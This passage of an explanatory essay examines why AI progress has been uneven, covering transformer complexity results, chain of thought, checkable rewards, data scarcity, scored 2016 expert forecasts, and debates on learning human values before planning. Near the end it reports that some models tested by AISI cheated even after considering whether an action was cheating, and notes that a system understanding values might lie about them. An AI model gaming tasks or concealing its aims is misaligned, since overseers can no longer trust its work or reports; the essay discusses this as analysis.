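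The hundred-step argument shows only that a short solution exists. Training may not find it, and there may be too few examples to learn it from. A task that takes people an hour also does not necessarily need a long sequence of steps, because people may be using a slow method.

### Following a chain of notes

Suppose eight numbered boxes each contain a note with the number of another box. Someone starts at box 3 and has to follow four notes.

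| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One note on | 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Two notes on | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Four notes on | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The obvious method uses only the first row of notes. Box 3 leads to 1, then 5, then 2, then 7. A language model with a chain of thought can write down these four numbers, looking up one note for each. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a single-layer transformer needs a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the number of notes it follows.

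A deeper network can take a shortcut. It first works out, for all eight boxes at once, where two notes lead. Applying that row to itself gives the result of four notes, and doing so again gives eight. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) uses this doubling to follow *k* notes with

1 + log₂ *k*

layers. Eleven layers are therefore enough for 1,024 notes. The construction lets every position draw on every other, whereas a model that generates text can only look back at earlier ones.

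Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled independently, so ten helpers would speed up the work. In a hard puzzle, the helpers would have to wait for one another because each blank depends on the others.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

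Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. The table lists three relevant classes, from smallest to largest.

| Class | What solving its problems takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | A circuit with a fixed number of layers, however long the input | Does a list contain more ones than zeros? |
| P | A number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square | Does a route exist through a network of one-way streets? |
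| PSPACE | An amount of memory that grows no faster than such a power, with no limit on time | Can any sequence of actions reach a goal? |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, realistic numerical precision and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth and a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates in these circuits perform simple logic or take a majority vote. The proofs replace each calculation in a transformer layer with a small circuit. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth too.

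According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer would probably have to be impractically large to get beyond TC⁰ through width alone, but adding layers slowly as the input gets longer would probably be enough.

A chain of thought lets a transformer compute for more steps without adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it works out the current symbol by adding up the recorded movements to get the machine's position, finding the last visit to that position, and looking up the symbol written there.

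The gain depends on how the number of steps in the chain grows with the length of the input. If it grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little or nothing. If it grows as the square, the transformer can decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. If it can grow as any fixed power, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those solvable in polynomial time.

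These theorems fit the history well. They suggest that recognition should come first and that mathematics and planning should improve once models can write out their steps, as happened after 2022. But one good reason for caution is that nobody has proved that P is larger than TC⁰, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, although most researchers believe it. Another is that the limits concern inputs of unbounded length. By doubling, a network with 100 layers could in principle follow more notes than any text contains.

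Actual models also fall short of what the theorems allow. A single majority gate can decide whether a list has more ones than zeros, but Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, found that GPT-5.2's chain of thought on this task grew roughly in proportion to the list's length. Performance dropped substantially when they limited the chain too tightly. They attribute this to a limit on how much information a transformer can gather while producing one token. So circuit depth is only one reason a model needs more steps.

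### Why planning is hard in general

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In the problems he studied, the world is a list of conditions, each true or false, and every action requires some conditions and changes others. The result holds even if each action requires only two conditions and changes only two.

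Plans can also be extremely long. In one puzzle, a row of switches starts with all of them off, and the goal is to have only the leftmost switch on. The player may flip the rightmost switch at any time, but may flip any other only if the switch immediately to its right is on and all those further right are off. Three switches take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and thirty take more than a billion.

Checking whether such a plan exists takes little memory, though it may take impractically long. A program can try each possible halfway state and test whether one plan leads from the start to that state and another leads from there to the goal, then split each half in the same way. Thirty splits reduce a billion moves to one, so the program has to remember only about thirty states at a time.

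The theorem is weak evidence about the gap between machines and people, because planning in general is equally hard for both. As Bylander puts it, no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. People cope because most everyday problems have shortcuts. Blocksworld has one too. In a slightly modified version of the puzzle, the planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. The difficulty of planning in general therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's failures on Blocksworld.

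### Thinking longer about the wrong picture

If too few steps were the main problem, models that reason at length should also do well at everyday visual tasks. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TuringSpace* with 125 puzzles in a web browser. In one, the player moves a sofa round the corner of a corridor, and in another, the player drags cars aside to let a red one out. The player sees a new picture after each action and has no time limit. The human players, who were three of the researchers, solved 94.1% of the puzzles at about half a minute per puzzle, while GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%.

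Across ten models, those that wrote more before acting tended to solve fewer puzzles. GPT-6 Astra used 319 tokens of reasoning per attempt, while Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and solved only 32% of the puzzles. More reasoning still helped some models. When Ding and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra from 67.2% to 83.2%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly improved.

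To find out what the extra reasoning did, the researchers examined 293 failed attempts by three open models. In 68% of them, the mistaken belief that decided the outcome appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned that belief in 89% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In one case, a model correctly calculated where a falling block would land and then submitted its original wrong answer. In 74% of the attempts, the models reported details that weren't in the picture. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the attempts, and one researcher checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 92% of them.

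The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every case where reasoning corrected a mistake in time. It also comes from weaker models. For the three strongest models, the study traced 57% of failures to misreading the screen. The number of steps doesn't explain these errors, because the models had plenty of steps left and a fresh picture of the screen.

Some visual tasks may still need long sequences of steps. Liu and colleagues give the example of balls that collide out of sight. A viewer who has lost track of them must work through every collision since the last clear view, one after another. In *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra did worst on puzzles that involve following a scene over time, solving 52%. Extra steps might help with those puzzles, but seeing whether a sofa touches a wall shouldn't need many.

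### Answers that a program can check

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work on chain of thought, offered another explanation in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025). He points out that some tasks, such as Sudoku and crosswords, are much easier to check than to solve. His "law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning. A model that solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts on average has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If a program can check the answers, it can reward the successful attempt, so nobody has to write a solution. Without such a program, there is no automatic way to pick out the successful attempt.

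On this view, board games, mathematics and programming should advance fastest, and open-ended work should follow slowly. Objectives should come last because no test covers every situation a model may encounter. This order matches progress since 2024 better than the orders expected on the other views.

The explanation that progress is faster where answers can be checked fits the earlier years less well. No program could check whether a new photograph showed a fox, so people had to supply the labels. Machine translation also became useful while the automatic scores for its quality were still crude. Supervised learning needs stored answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs a way to judge new ones. Calling both "checkable" would make the explanation too flexible to test.

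Rewarding a vision-language model for its final answer is also a poor way to teach it vision. Yang and colleagues explain that the reward makes whole answers more or less likely and affects the model's attention to the picture only indirectly. A wrong answer gets no reward whether the model looked in the wrong place or reasoned badly. They therefore had the model attempt each question several times and trained it to match its attention pattern in the weaker attempts to that of the best one. This improved results on seven tests at two model sizes.

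Repeated failure doesn't reliably improve vision either. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), an AI agent wrote and revised programs for a robot over 123 rounds. One task was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. In the last twenty rounds, every trial in three of the four series of fridge trials failed because the vision software couldn't find the right region and typically picked the shelf below. The agent could tell that its program had failed, but rewriting the program didn't make the vision software better at identifying the top shelf.

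### What people write down and what they leave out

The fourth explanation is that some kinds of data are scarce. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Reading that much text aloud at 150 words a minute would take more than a billion hours. In the same year, Physical Intelligence trained its first robot model on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings. People had already written the text for one another, but a robot company has to pay for most of its recordings.

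Writers also leave out much of what everyone can see. A farmer describing a day of ploughing has no reason to mention that the chains were taut, which is the fact the leading models missed in the photograph of the horses. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes text as a narrow channel for such unspoken knowledge and suggests that combining text with pictures and other signals would widen it.

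If the amount of available data set the pace, language would advance fastest, captioned pictures next, and robots slowest. That would explain the trouble with everyday scenes, the failures in homes, and the nearly unusable translations into Maasai. But image recognition succeeded before language models did, even though text was already plentiful, and AlphaZero needed no human games. A shortage of data also doesn't explain the slow progress on objectives, because people have written an enormous amount about what they want and think is right.

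The training experiment in *TuringSpace* supports the data explanation more directly. Ding and colleagues used each puzzle's program to generate new versions with solutions, then trained a small model to copy 55,000 of the solutions. The model's score on the puzzles rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3's. Its score also rose from 50.5% to 60.4% on questions about videos of real rooms, and from 38.3% to 58.1% on a test of pointing to places where a robot might put something.

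A program checked the solutions, but the model learned by imitation and received no reward for its own answers. The gains are therefore better evidence for the value of labelled examples and data than for Wei's law. The researchers also left the image encoder unchanged during training, so the image tokens must already have contained information that the model had not learned to use. Wang and colleagues had found the same with much simpler puzzles.

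### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easy to make computers reason like adults but hard to make them see and move like one-year-olds. Computers could, for example, play draughts and do well on intelligence tests. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had improved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels effortless because people have so much well-tuned machinery for it, while reasoning feels hard because they are not very good at it.

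Moravec's argument implies that machines should master perception and movement last. This fits 2026 well, when AI can prove famous conjectures but household robots are still clumsy. But networks matched people at labelling photographs and transcribing some telephone calls years before language models could reliably solve school mathematics problems.

Moravec's supporters could reply that naming 120 breeds of dog is not an ancient skill. Evolution shaped animals to judge distance, grasp things and avoid falling, which are the abilities machines still lack. The distinction is fair, and it fits the computer scientist Judea Pearl's remark, which Darwiche quotes, that eagles and snakes had better vision than any machine. But it is easy to draw once the results are known, so Moravec's supporters would need to say beforehand which visual skills count as old.

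The hundred-step argument and Moravec's paradox are compatible. Recognition may need only a hundred sequential steps and still require enormous computation, because billions of neurons take part in each step. That much parallel computation was far too expensive in 1988. Graphics chips had made it affordable by 2012, which helps explain why recognition then improved so suddenly. Moravec's timescale of hundreds of millions of years is a poor guide to when machines will gain an ability, because it doesn't reflect such changes in technology.

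### The five explanations and the record

The table compares the explanations with seven areas. "Fits" means that the area advanced about when one would expect from that explanation.

| Area and record | Labels | Steps in sequence | Automatic checks | Data supply | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early image recognition: fast from 2012 | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Translation: useful by 2016, often level with professionals by 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fits |
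| Games: fast from 2016 with search, unfamiliar games in 2026 | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Mathematics: slow until 2022, very fast from 2024 | Fails | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly |
| Everyday visual inference: still well below people | Partly | Fails | Partly | Fits | Fits |
| Robotics: slow outside arranged settings | Fits | Fails | Partly | Fits | Fits |
| Objectives: uneven and hard to measure | Fits | No prediction | Fits | Fails | No prediction |

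Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, robot tasks get "partly" under automatic checks because success is easy to detect in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. Counting the verdicts would be misleading, because the same cause can affect several rows and anyone proposing an explanation today already knows most of the record.

Most explanations for the uneven progress point to different things a system needs. A network needs enough steps to express a solution, a training signal that separates good answers from bad, and data that covers the situation. It may be unable to do a task until all three are in place. Image recognition had all three in 2012. Cooking robots have enough steps but too little data.

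Longer chains of thought and training on checkable answers probably both helped models improve at mathematics, but they arrived almost together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI's o1 wrote much longer chains of thought than earlier models and had also trained on answers that a program could check. Wei's experiments in 2022 suggest that extra steps help by themselves, because they raised scores without any such training. But reliable results on hard problems came only after reinforcement learning.

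### Checkable against uncheckable

Since 2024, dividing tasks into those a program can check and those it can't has described language models' work better than dividing them into perception and planning. Planning includes both kinds of task. Models plan long proofs and finish unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, but METR found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Knowing only that these tasks all involve planning would not have been enough to predict which would go well. The older division also doesn't explain why progress on objectives has been slow, while the newer one naturally places them among the tasks a program can't check.

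The strongest objection to the view that checkability determines how fast a skill advances comes from vision and robotics. A program checks every answer in *TuringSpace*, and anyone can see whether a plug is in its socket, but machines still do much worse than people at both tasks. On that view, these tasks should have advanced along with mathematics.

Defenders can reply that progress depends on whether developers have large numbers of quick, easy checks and have trained on them. A computer can grade thousands of proofs in the time a robot takes to attempt one kitchen task, and someone then has to reset the kitchen. Few developers had much reason to generate millions of puzzles about sofas in corridors. The reply is reasonable, but defenders who make it concede part of the objection. They are attributing much of the difference to the time and labor of checking and the supply of data, which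 are also what separate text from the physical world.

The two accounts lead to different expectations for the next few years. If progress depends mainly on how easily answers can be checked, scores on puzzles like those in *TuringSpace* should soon reach human level, because programs can generate unlimited practice puzzles, and the gains should carry over to ordinary photographs. If vision is a separate obstacle, models will master the puzzles they practise but still misjudge unfamiliar scenes, such as a shelf they haven't seen before. The small model improved on videos of real rooms, which favours the first account, but it still got about four in ten questions wrong.

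## What experts predicted about the order, and what happened

Predictions from 2016 are a harder test than explanations written today, because the forecasters had seen AlphaGo win but had never used a language model that could write an essay. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015, and 352 responded.

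### Thirty-two tasks and their dates

The researchers estimated when each of 32 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), who later scored the answers, quotes this definition. Such a date is hard to check, because a task may be feasible for years without any laboratory attempting it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a similar survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, instead asked when somebody would achieve each milestone and make it public.

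At least 24 people considered each task. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities and took the point at which the average reached 50%. The table sorts some of the tasks by the part of an agent each mainly tests.

| Part | Tasks, with the median number of years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Perception | Transcribing varied accents in noise as well as a typical person (7.8), translating as well as a fluent amateur (8), recognising an object after seeing one picture of it (9.4) |
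| Control | Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee (5.6), assembling any Lego set (8.4) |
| Planning in games | Winning the World Series of Poker (3.6), beating professional testers at all Atari games (8.8), beating the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had (17.6) |
| Planning in mathematics | Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an American student competition (33.8), routinely producing theorems fit for top journals (43.4) |
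| Objective | No task |

These researchers didn't expect perception to come first. They thought a robot would fold laundry about two years before a computer could transcribe noisy speech. The only large gap in their predicted dates was between mathematics and nearly everything else.

None of the survey's tasks concerned objectives, but it included a question about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced system may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. The share of respondents who considered this problem harder than others in AI rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2023. Those answers fit the slow and uneven progress since, but nobody can score them as forecasts because they don't include dates.

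### Scoring the predicted order

The scorecard below covers eight of the tasks. The due dates add each median to the middle of 2016.

| Task | Predicted rank | Due | Actual rank | Reached | Evidence for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 1 | 2020 | 1 | July 2019 | The program Pluribus beat professionals; Levermore counts the task as done |
| Laundry | 2 | 2022 | 7= | Not yet | Figure's trial in 30 homes |
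| Transcription | 3 | 2024 | 3 | By February 2023 | Levermore |
| Translation | 4 | 2024 | 4 | By mid-2025 | WMT's 2025 competition |
| Lego | 5 | 2024 | 7= | Not yet | RoboDojo's tests on real robots |
| Atari | 6 | 2025 | 2 | March 2020 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in 57 games |
| Putnam | 7 | 2050 | 5 | November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam; the best student scored 90 |
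| Publishable theorems | 8 | 2059 | 6 | 2026 | Proofs of famous conjectures by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |

One way to compare the two orders is to take every pair of tasks and check whether the one predicted to come first did so. Eight tasks make 28 pairs. The pair of laundry and Lego has no result yet, which leaves 27. If *C* is the number of pairs in the right order and *D* the number in the wrong order, then

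agreement = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

The researchers ordered 17 pairs correctly and 10 incorrectly, which gives an agreement score of 0.26. A perfect prediction scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a completely reversed order scores −1, so the researchers did only modestly better than guessing.

Eight of the ten wrong pairs involve laundry or Lego. Without those two tasks, the researchers had 13 of 15 pairs right, an agreement of 0.73. They therefore ordered the tasks that don't need a body well, including putting mathematics last. But their dates for mathematics were far too late. They expected the Putnam to take 34 years, and it took about nine and a half.

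Three outcomes are doubtful. The Atari task covers all Atari games, but Agent57 played a standard selection of 57, and Levermore marks the task as not reached. The mathematical task requires a system to work routinely and autonomously and to think of the theorems itself, but people chose the conjectures that models proved in 2026. If both tasks count as "not yet", the researchers got 17 of 22 pairs right, an agreement of 0.55.

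The classification of transcription affects the result more. Levermore counts it as done, but recognisers still make many more errors in noise and with some accents. If transcription counts as "not yet" and the other two as done, only 13 of 25 pairs are right and the agreement falls to 0.04. So the result could be anything from useless to fairly good, depending on how strictly one reads three descriptions.

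The predicted ranks are also less precise than they look. The medians for transcription, translation, Lego and Atari all fall within a single year, and only 33 to 42 people considered each task. But leaving out the six pairs among those four tasks makes little difference, since 14 of the remaining 21 pairs are in the right order.

### A score for all 32 tasks

Levermore examined the whole list in February 2023. He judged that 10 tasks had been achieved, when the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how far probabilities are from the truth:

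Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Making all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5 gave worse scores, between 0.24 and 0.29. Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, though only once, and the score rose to 0.31, so the researchers apparently knew something about which tasks would come sooner.

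But someone who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share of tasks Levermore judged AI had achieved, would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers' score is therefore weak evidence that they could predict which tasks AI would achieve by then. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, though, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down probably hurt their score a little. Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The forecasts for the two mathematical tasks still looked good at that point, because AI had achieved neither.

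### How the dates moved in 2022 and 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. However, they were later than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks compared.

That second result partly reflects how the survey worked. Respondents estimated how many years away each task was, even if a machine had already done it. The first survey's forecast for poker was 2020, so any answer above zero years in 2022 moved it later. Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, criticised the 2022 respondents for misjudging milestones that AI had already reached. Their mistakes give some reason to suspect that the apparent accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck.

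By contrast, the forecast for AI success in the Putnam mathematics competition moved earlier. Respondents in 2016 expected it in about 2050, but those in 2023 gave it at least even odds within ten years. The 2023 respondents still thought AI would take much longer to prove theorems fit for top journals, and they expected it to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove such theorems.

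Among people who named a year for each probability, the typical answer fell between 2022 and 2023 by 2.7 years for transcription, 2.9 years for the Putnam and 0.7 years for laundry. It rose by 0.4 years for Lego and hardly changed for publishable theorems. Given how much the answers varied, only the change for transcription was clearly more than chance.

The predicted order had improved by 2023, with laundry now behind transcription, translation and Atari. But the respondents still expected both laundry and Lego to come before both mathematical tasks. All four of those comparisons turned out wrong within about three years, even though these researchers had already seen ChatGPT.

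The wording of the questions also made a large difference. Some people named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. A difference of a year or two between tasks or surveys therefore means little.

### A dispute about planning

Surveys that only ask experts for dates don't show why they disagree. Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about what deep learning could not do. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. They named 40 limitations. Cremer then identified five issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support opposite conclusions: abstraction, generalisation, causal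 models, planning, and whether a system must learn by acting on the world.

Experts disagreed about whether deep learning systems would develop long-term, hierarchical planning if their training environments were complex enough. Optimists thought that new skills such as reasoning and planning might emerge as networks, data and computing power grew, while pessimists thought that essential ideas were missing and that more computing power would not supply them. This is close to the disagreement between Alexander's biologist and his engineer, except that here planning was explicitly one of several questions in dispute.

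The scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the proofs of 2026 showed that the optimists were right about the ability. The pessimists can still claim to have been partly right about how it would happen, because bigger networks also needed chains of thought, checkable rewards and better harnesses. It is partly a matter of taste whether to call those the missing insights or ordinary engineering, but nobody had to program a separate planner into the models.

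The evidence on the other four disputes is more mixed. The optimists' case on abstraction, generalisation and causal models is stronger for text and simple games than for photographs and robots. On learning by acting, language models made a lot of progress from text alone, but robots seem to need far more practice than they have had.

Cremer chose the interviewees for the variety of their arguments and didn't ask them for dates, so the study can't show which group forecast better. It shows that planning was still an open question in 2019 among people who studied the subject closely, whereas the median dates for mathematics in the 2016 survey suggest it was settled.

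### Forecasting from an uneven record

The forecasts for mathematics failed because researchers took the weakness of networks at reasoning in 2016 as a guide to the next three or four decades. In the failed forecasts for laundry and Lego, they seem to have made a different mistake, ranking tasks by how hard they are for people. A shop assistant can fold shirts, while only a few students excel at the Putnam. Moravec had warned in 1988 against assuming that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines.

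The forecasts for poker, transcription and translation were right to within a year or two. In 2016, researchers could track measured yearly progress on speech and translation, and programs were already close to beating professionals at two-player poker. No network had scored well enough on the Putnam math competition to give researchers a trend to extend. In this small sample, forecasts were accurate when researchers could extend a trend and wrong when they had to guess how long a missing ability would take to appear.

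More recent forecasts fit that pattern only in part. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined predictions of its survey respondents were about right on 2025 benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change over time, so later scores may be lower, but the experts were evidently still underestimating progress on work that a program can check.

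They may have done so again in 2026. In April, AI could complete software tasks of 1.5 hours on METR's scale with 80% success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by December and eight hours by 2030. That implies a doubling about every seven months in 2026, then about every two and a half years. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert expected such a slowdown. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected eight hours by 2028.

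The record gives little support for reversing the old order and predicting that sight and robotics will now lag for decades. Speech recognition was ahead of theorem proving in 2016, but the size of that gap didn't indicate how long it would last. Today's gap between proving theorems and folding laundry may be equally misleading, especially if developers find a cheap way to give robots varied practice. The uneven progress does suggest that gains on one kind of task won't automatically carry over to another, so a model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor reason to expect a robot that can assemble Lego next year.

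Forecasts about driving depend more on physical work, because a company has to build cars and open each new city. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who checks his own 2018 predictions, counts only taxis with no human safety driver in the front seats. By that count, Waymo served five major American cities in 2025, and he believed its plan to reach ten in 2026. The 2016 researchers expected machines to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes makes that date look reasonable. But long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways, and Waymo's cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway in November.

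## Which part should come first

Researchers in the 2016 survey were asked when each ability would arrive, but not which they would like to see first. People who study the dangers of AI have long disagreed about the order. Some welcome early progress in perception, because nobody can aim a system at something it has no concept of. Others would build perception and prediction but hold back planning and goals. A more pessimistic group expects planning to advance faster than objectives whatever anyone prefers, because feedback from the world corrects false beliefs and bad plans but not bad aims.

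### Learning the concept before the goal

The case for early perception has three steps:

1. Developers can direct a system's behaviour at something only if the system can recognise it.
2. A network can learn from examples to recognise what people value, before it can make dangerous plans.
3. Developers can then attach the system's objective to the concept that the network has learned.

The argument's first step is too strong. AlphaZero needed no concept of victory, because ordinary code detected a win and supplied the reward. This method works for any aim a program can check. But nobody knows how to write a program that detects cruelty or a broken promise, so a system with aims like these needs a learned concept.

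In a 2016 Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander suggested that a network built to learn categories might learn morality much as children do. Hardly anyone can define "bird" exactly, but a child who hears the word applied to a sparrow and a raven, and finds out that a bat doesn't count, can soon name birds they have never seen. People used the category well for thousands of years before Darwin. Alexander suggested that children learn morality in much the same way, from adults who call hitting bad and sharing good.

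Alexander himself raised the standard objection that the network might learn that making people happy is good and conclude that it should inject everybody with heroin. He replied that humans learn from similar examples without drawing this conclusion, though he didn't know why. Perhaps the human brain generalises in a peculiar way that a network might not share, or perhaps forced heroin has more in common with the bad examples than with the good ones, in which case a network could learn this too.

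One reader pointed out that the labels may be wrong. If a teacher teaches that bats are birds and penguins aren't, the network will learn a slightly different category and apply it consistently. Nearly everyone probably has some false moral beliefs, and a network trained on their judgements would learn those too.

If the network learns the right concept, attaching an objective to it could be far easier than describing the objective from scratch. Suppose a network has a million concepts. Picking one takes about 20 yes-or-no choices, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, whereas writing down everything people mean by "harm" might take a book. Developers already do something similar when they make a reward model by retraining a language model on comparisons between responses. The reward model starts with what the language model has learned about people, so it only has to learn from the comparisons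 which parts of that should raise the score.

A short description can easily pick out the wrong concept, though. "What is good for the user" and "what the user will approve of" may take about the same number of choices to specify, and they agree on nearly all training examples, so training on approval could attach the objective to either one.

### Knowing what people want, and caring

Even a perfect concept of human values may not affect what a system does. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made this point about systems that improve themselves. A programmer who understands human values imperfectly writes the objective for an early, simple version. The system may later understand those values better than the programmer does, but its actions still follow from the original objective. Instructing the early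 version to become friendly once it is clever enough wouldn't help, because somebody would have to express "friendly" in a form that version could follow.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett asked whether GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished three abilities: understanding what people value, reliably telling anyone who asks how good or bad an outcome is, and acting to bring about good outcomes. A system with only the first might lie or keep quiet about what it understands. Barnett claimed only that GPT-4 had come close to ordinary people at the second. He concluded that developers would soon have a usable "human value function", which MIRI had expected to be hard to specify.

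Much of Barnett's evidence came from MIRI's own writing. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. To rescue their mother from a burning building, someone wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine can satisfy the wish by throwing her out. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a 2017 talk about the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett answered that GPT-4 generally does what people intend, and he didn't expect its successors to fail at anything like the cauldron task.

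Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligent system could predict what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human values because developers must instill them in the system's preferences, and a complex aim is harder to instill than a simple one. On this view, better predictions do little to solve that problem.

Bensinger compared Barnett's value function to a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. That program would also be short and give answers of about human quality, but nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Other commenters found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the planning system and follow its reasoning. They were right about the practical difference, but even well-informed advice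 is useful only if the planner acts on it.

Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. He thought the real question was whether much more powerful systems would do so robustly, without competing aims, in unfamiliar situations and under far stronger optimisation. He also said what would change his mind, for example models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules even without extra filters. Naming such evidence is more useful than arguing about the word "care". One of Barnett's defenders likewise asked what evidence would show that a model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them.

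People also disagreed about which concepts matter. One sceptic argued that a powerful system should learn to accept correction, limit its side effects and avoid optimising too hard. These are not everyday human values, so a system may learn them poorly from ordinary text. The reply was that people do write about them, and a language model is trained on what they wrote.

Barnett was right that the order of events was better than MIRI had expected. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer many ethical questions sensibly but solved hardly any of the disguised Blocksworld problems, so the concepts came before strong planning. In a remark Barnett quotes, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them had not predicted such language ability so early.

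Later evidence about behaviour fits Bensinger's point better, since some of the models AISI tested cheated even after considering whether an action would be cheating. Early progress in perception has evidently made it easier for people to tell a system what they want, but has not ensured that the system does it.

### Designs that hold back goals

The second argument starts from the idea that intelligence is only one ingredient of agency. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists three: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and being directed at goals. If intelligence alone provides most of the benefits, and the other two create most of the danger, developers should increase intelligence and restrict the rest. The argument also requires that developers can build intelligence separately and will keep it separate afterwards.

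In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed AI services as an alternative to a single machine with its own goals. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Some services develop other services, so AI research can speed up without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler argued that services could plan safely if developers divided the work into smaller tasks and had the system present options with their costs, benefits and risks. He also expected models of human approval to be available before advanced agents, much as Alexander had hoped.

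By 2026 companies were selling AI as a service, but mostly not in the form Drexler described. He gave translation as an example of a safe service, but a single general language model can now translate, write programs for robots and play unfamiliar games. Agents, which Drexler saw as one kind of product among many, have become one of the main ways people use these models.

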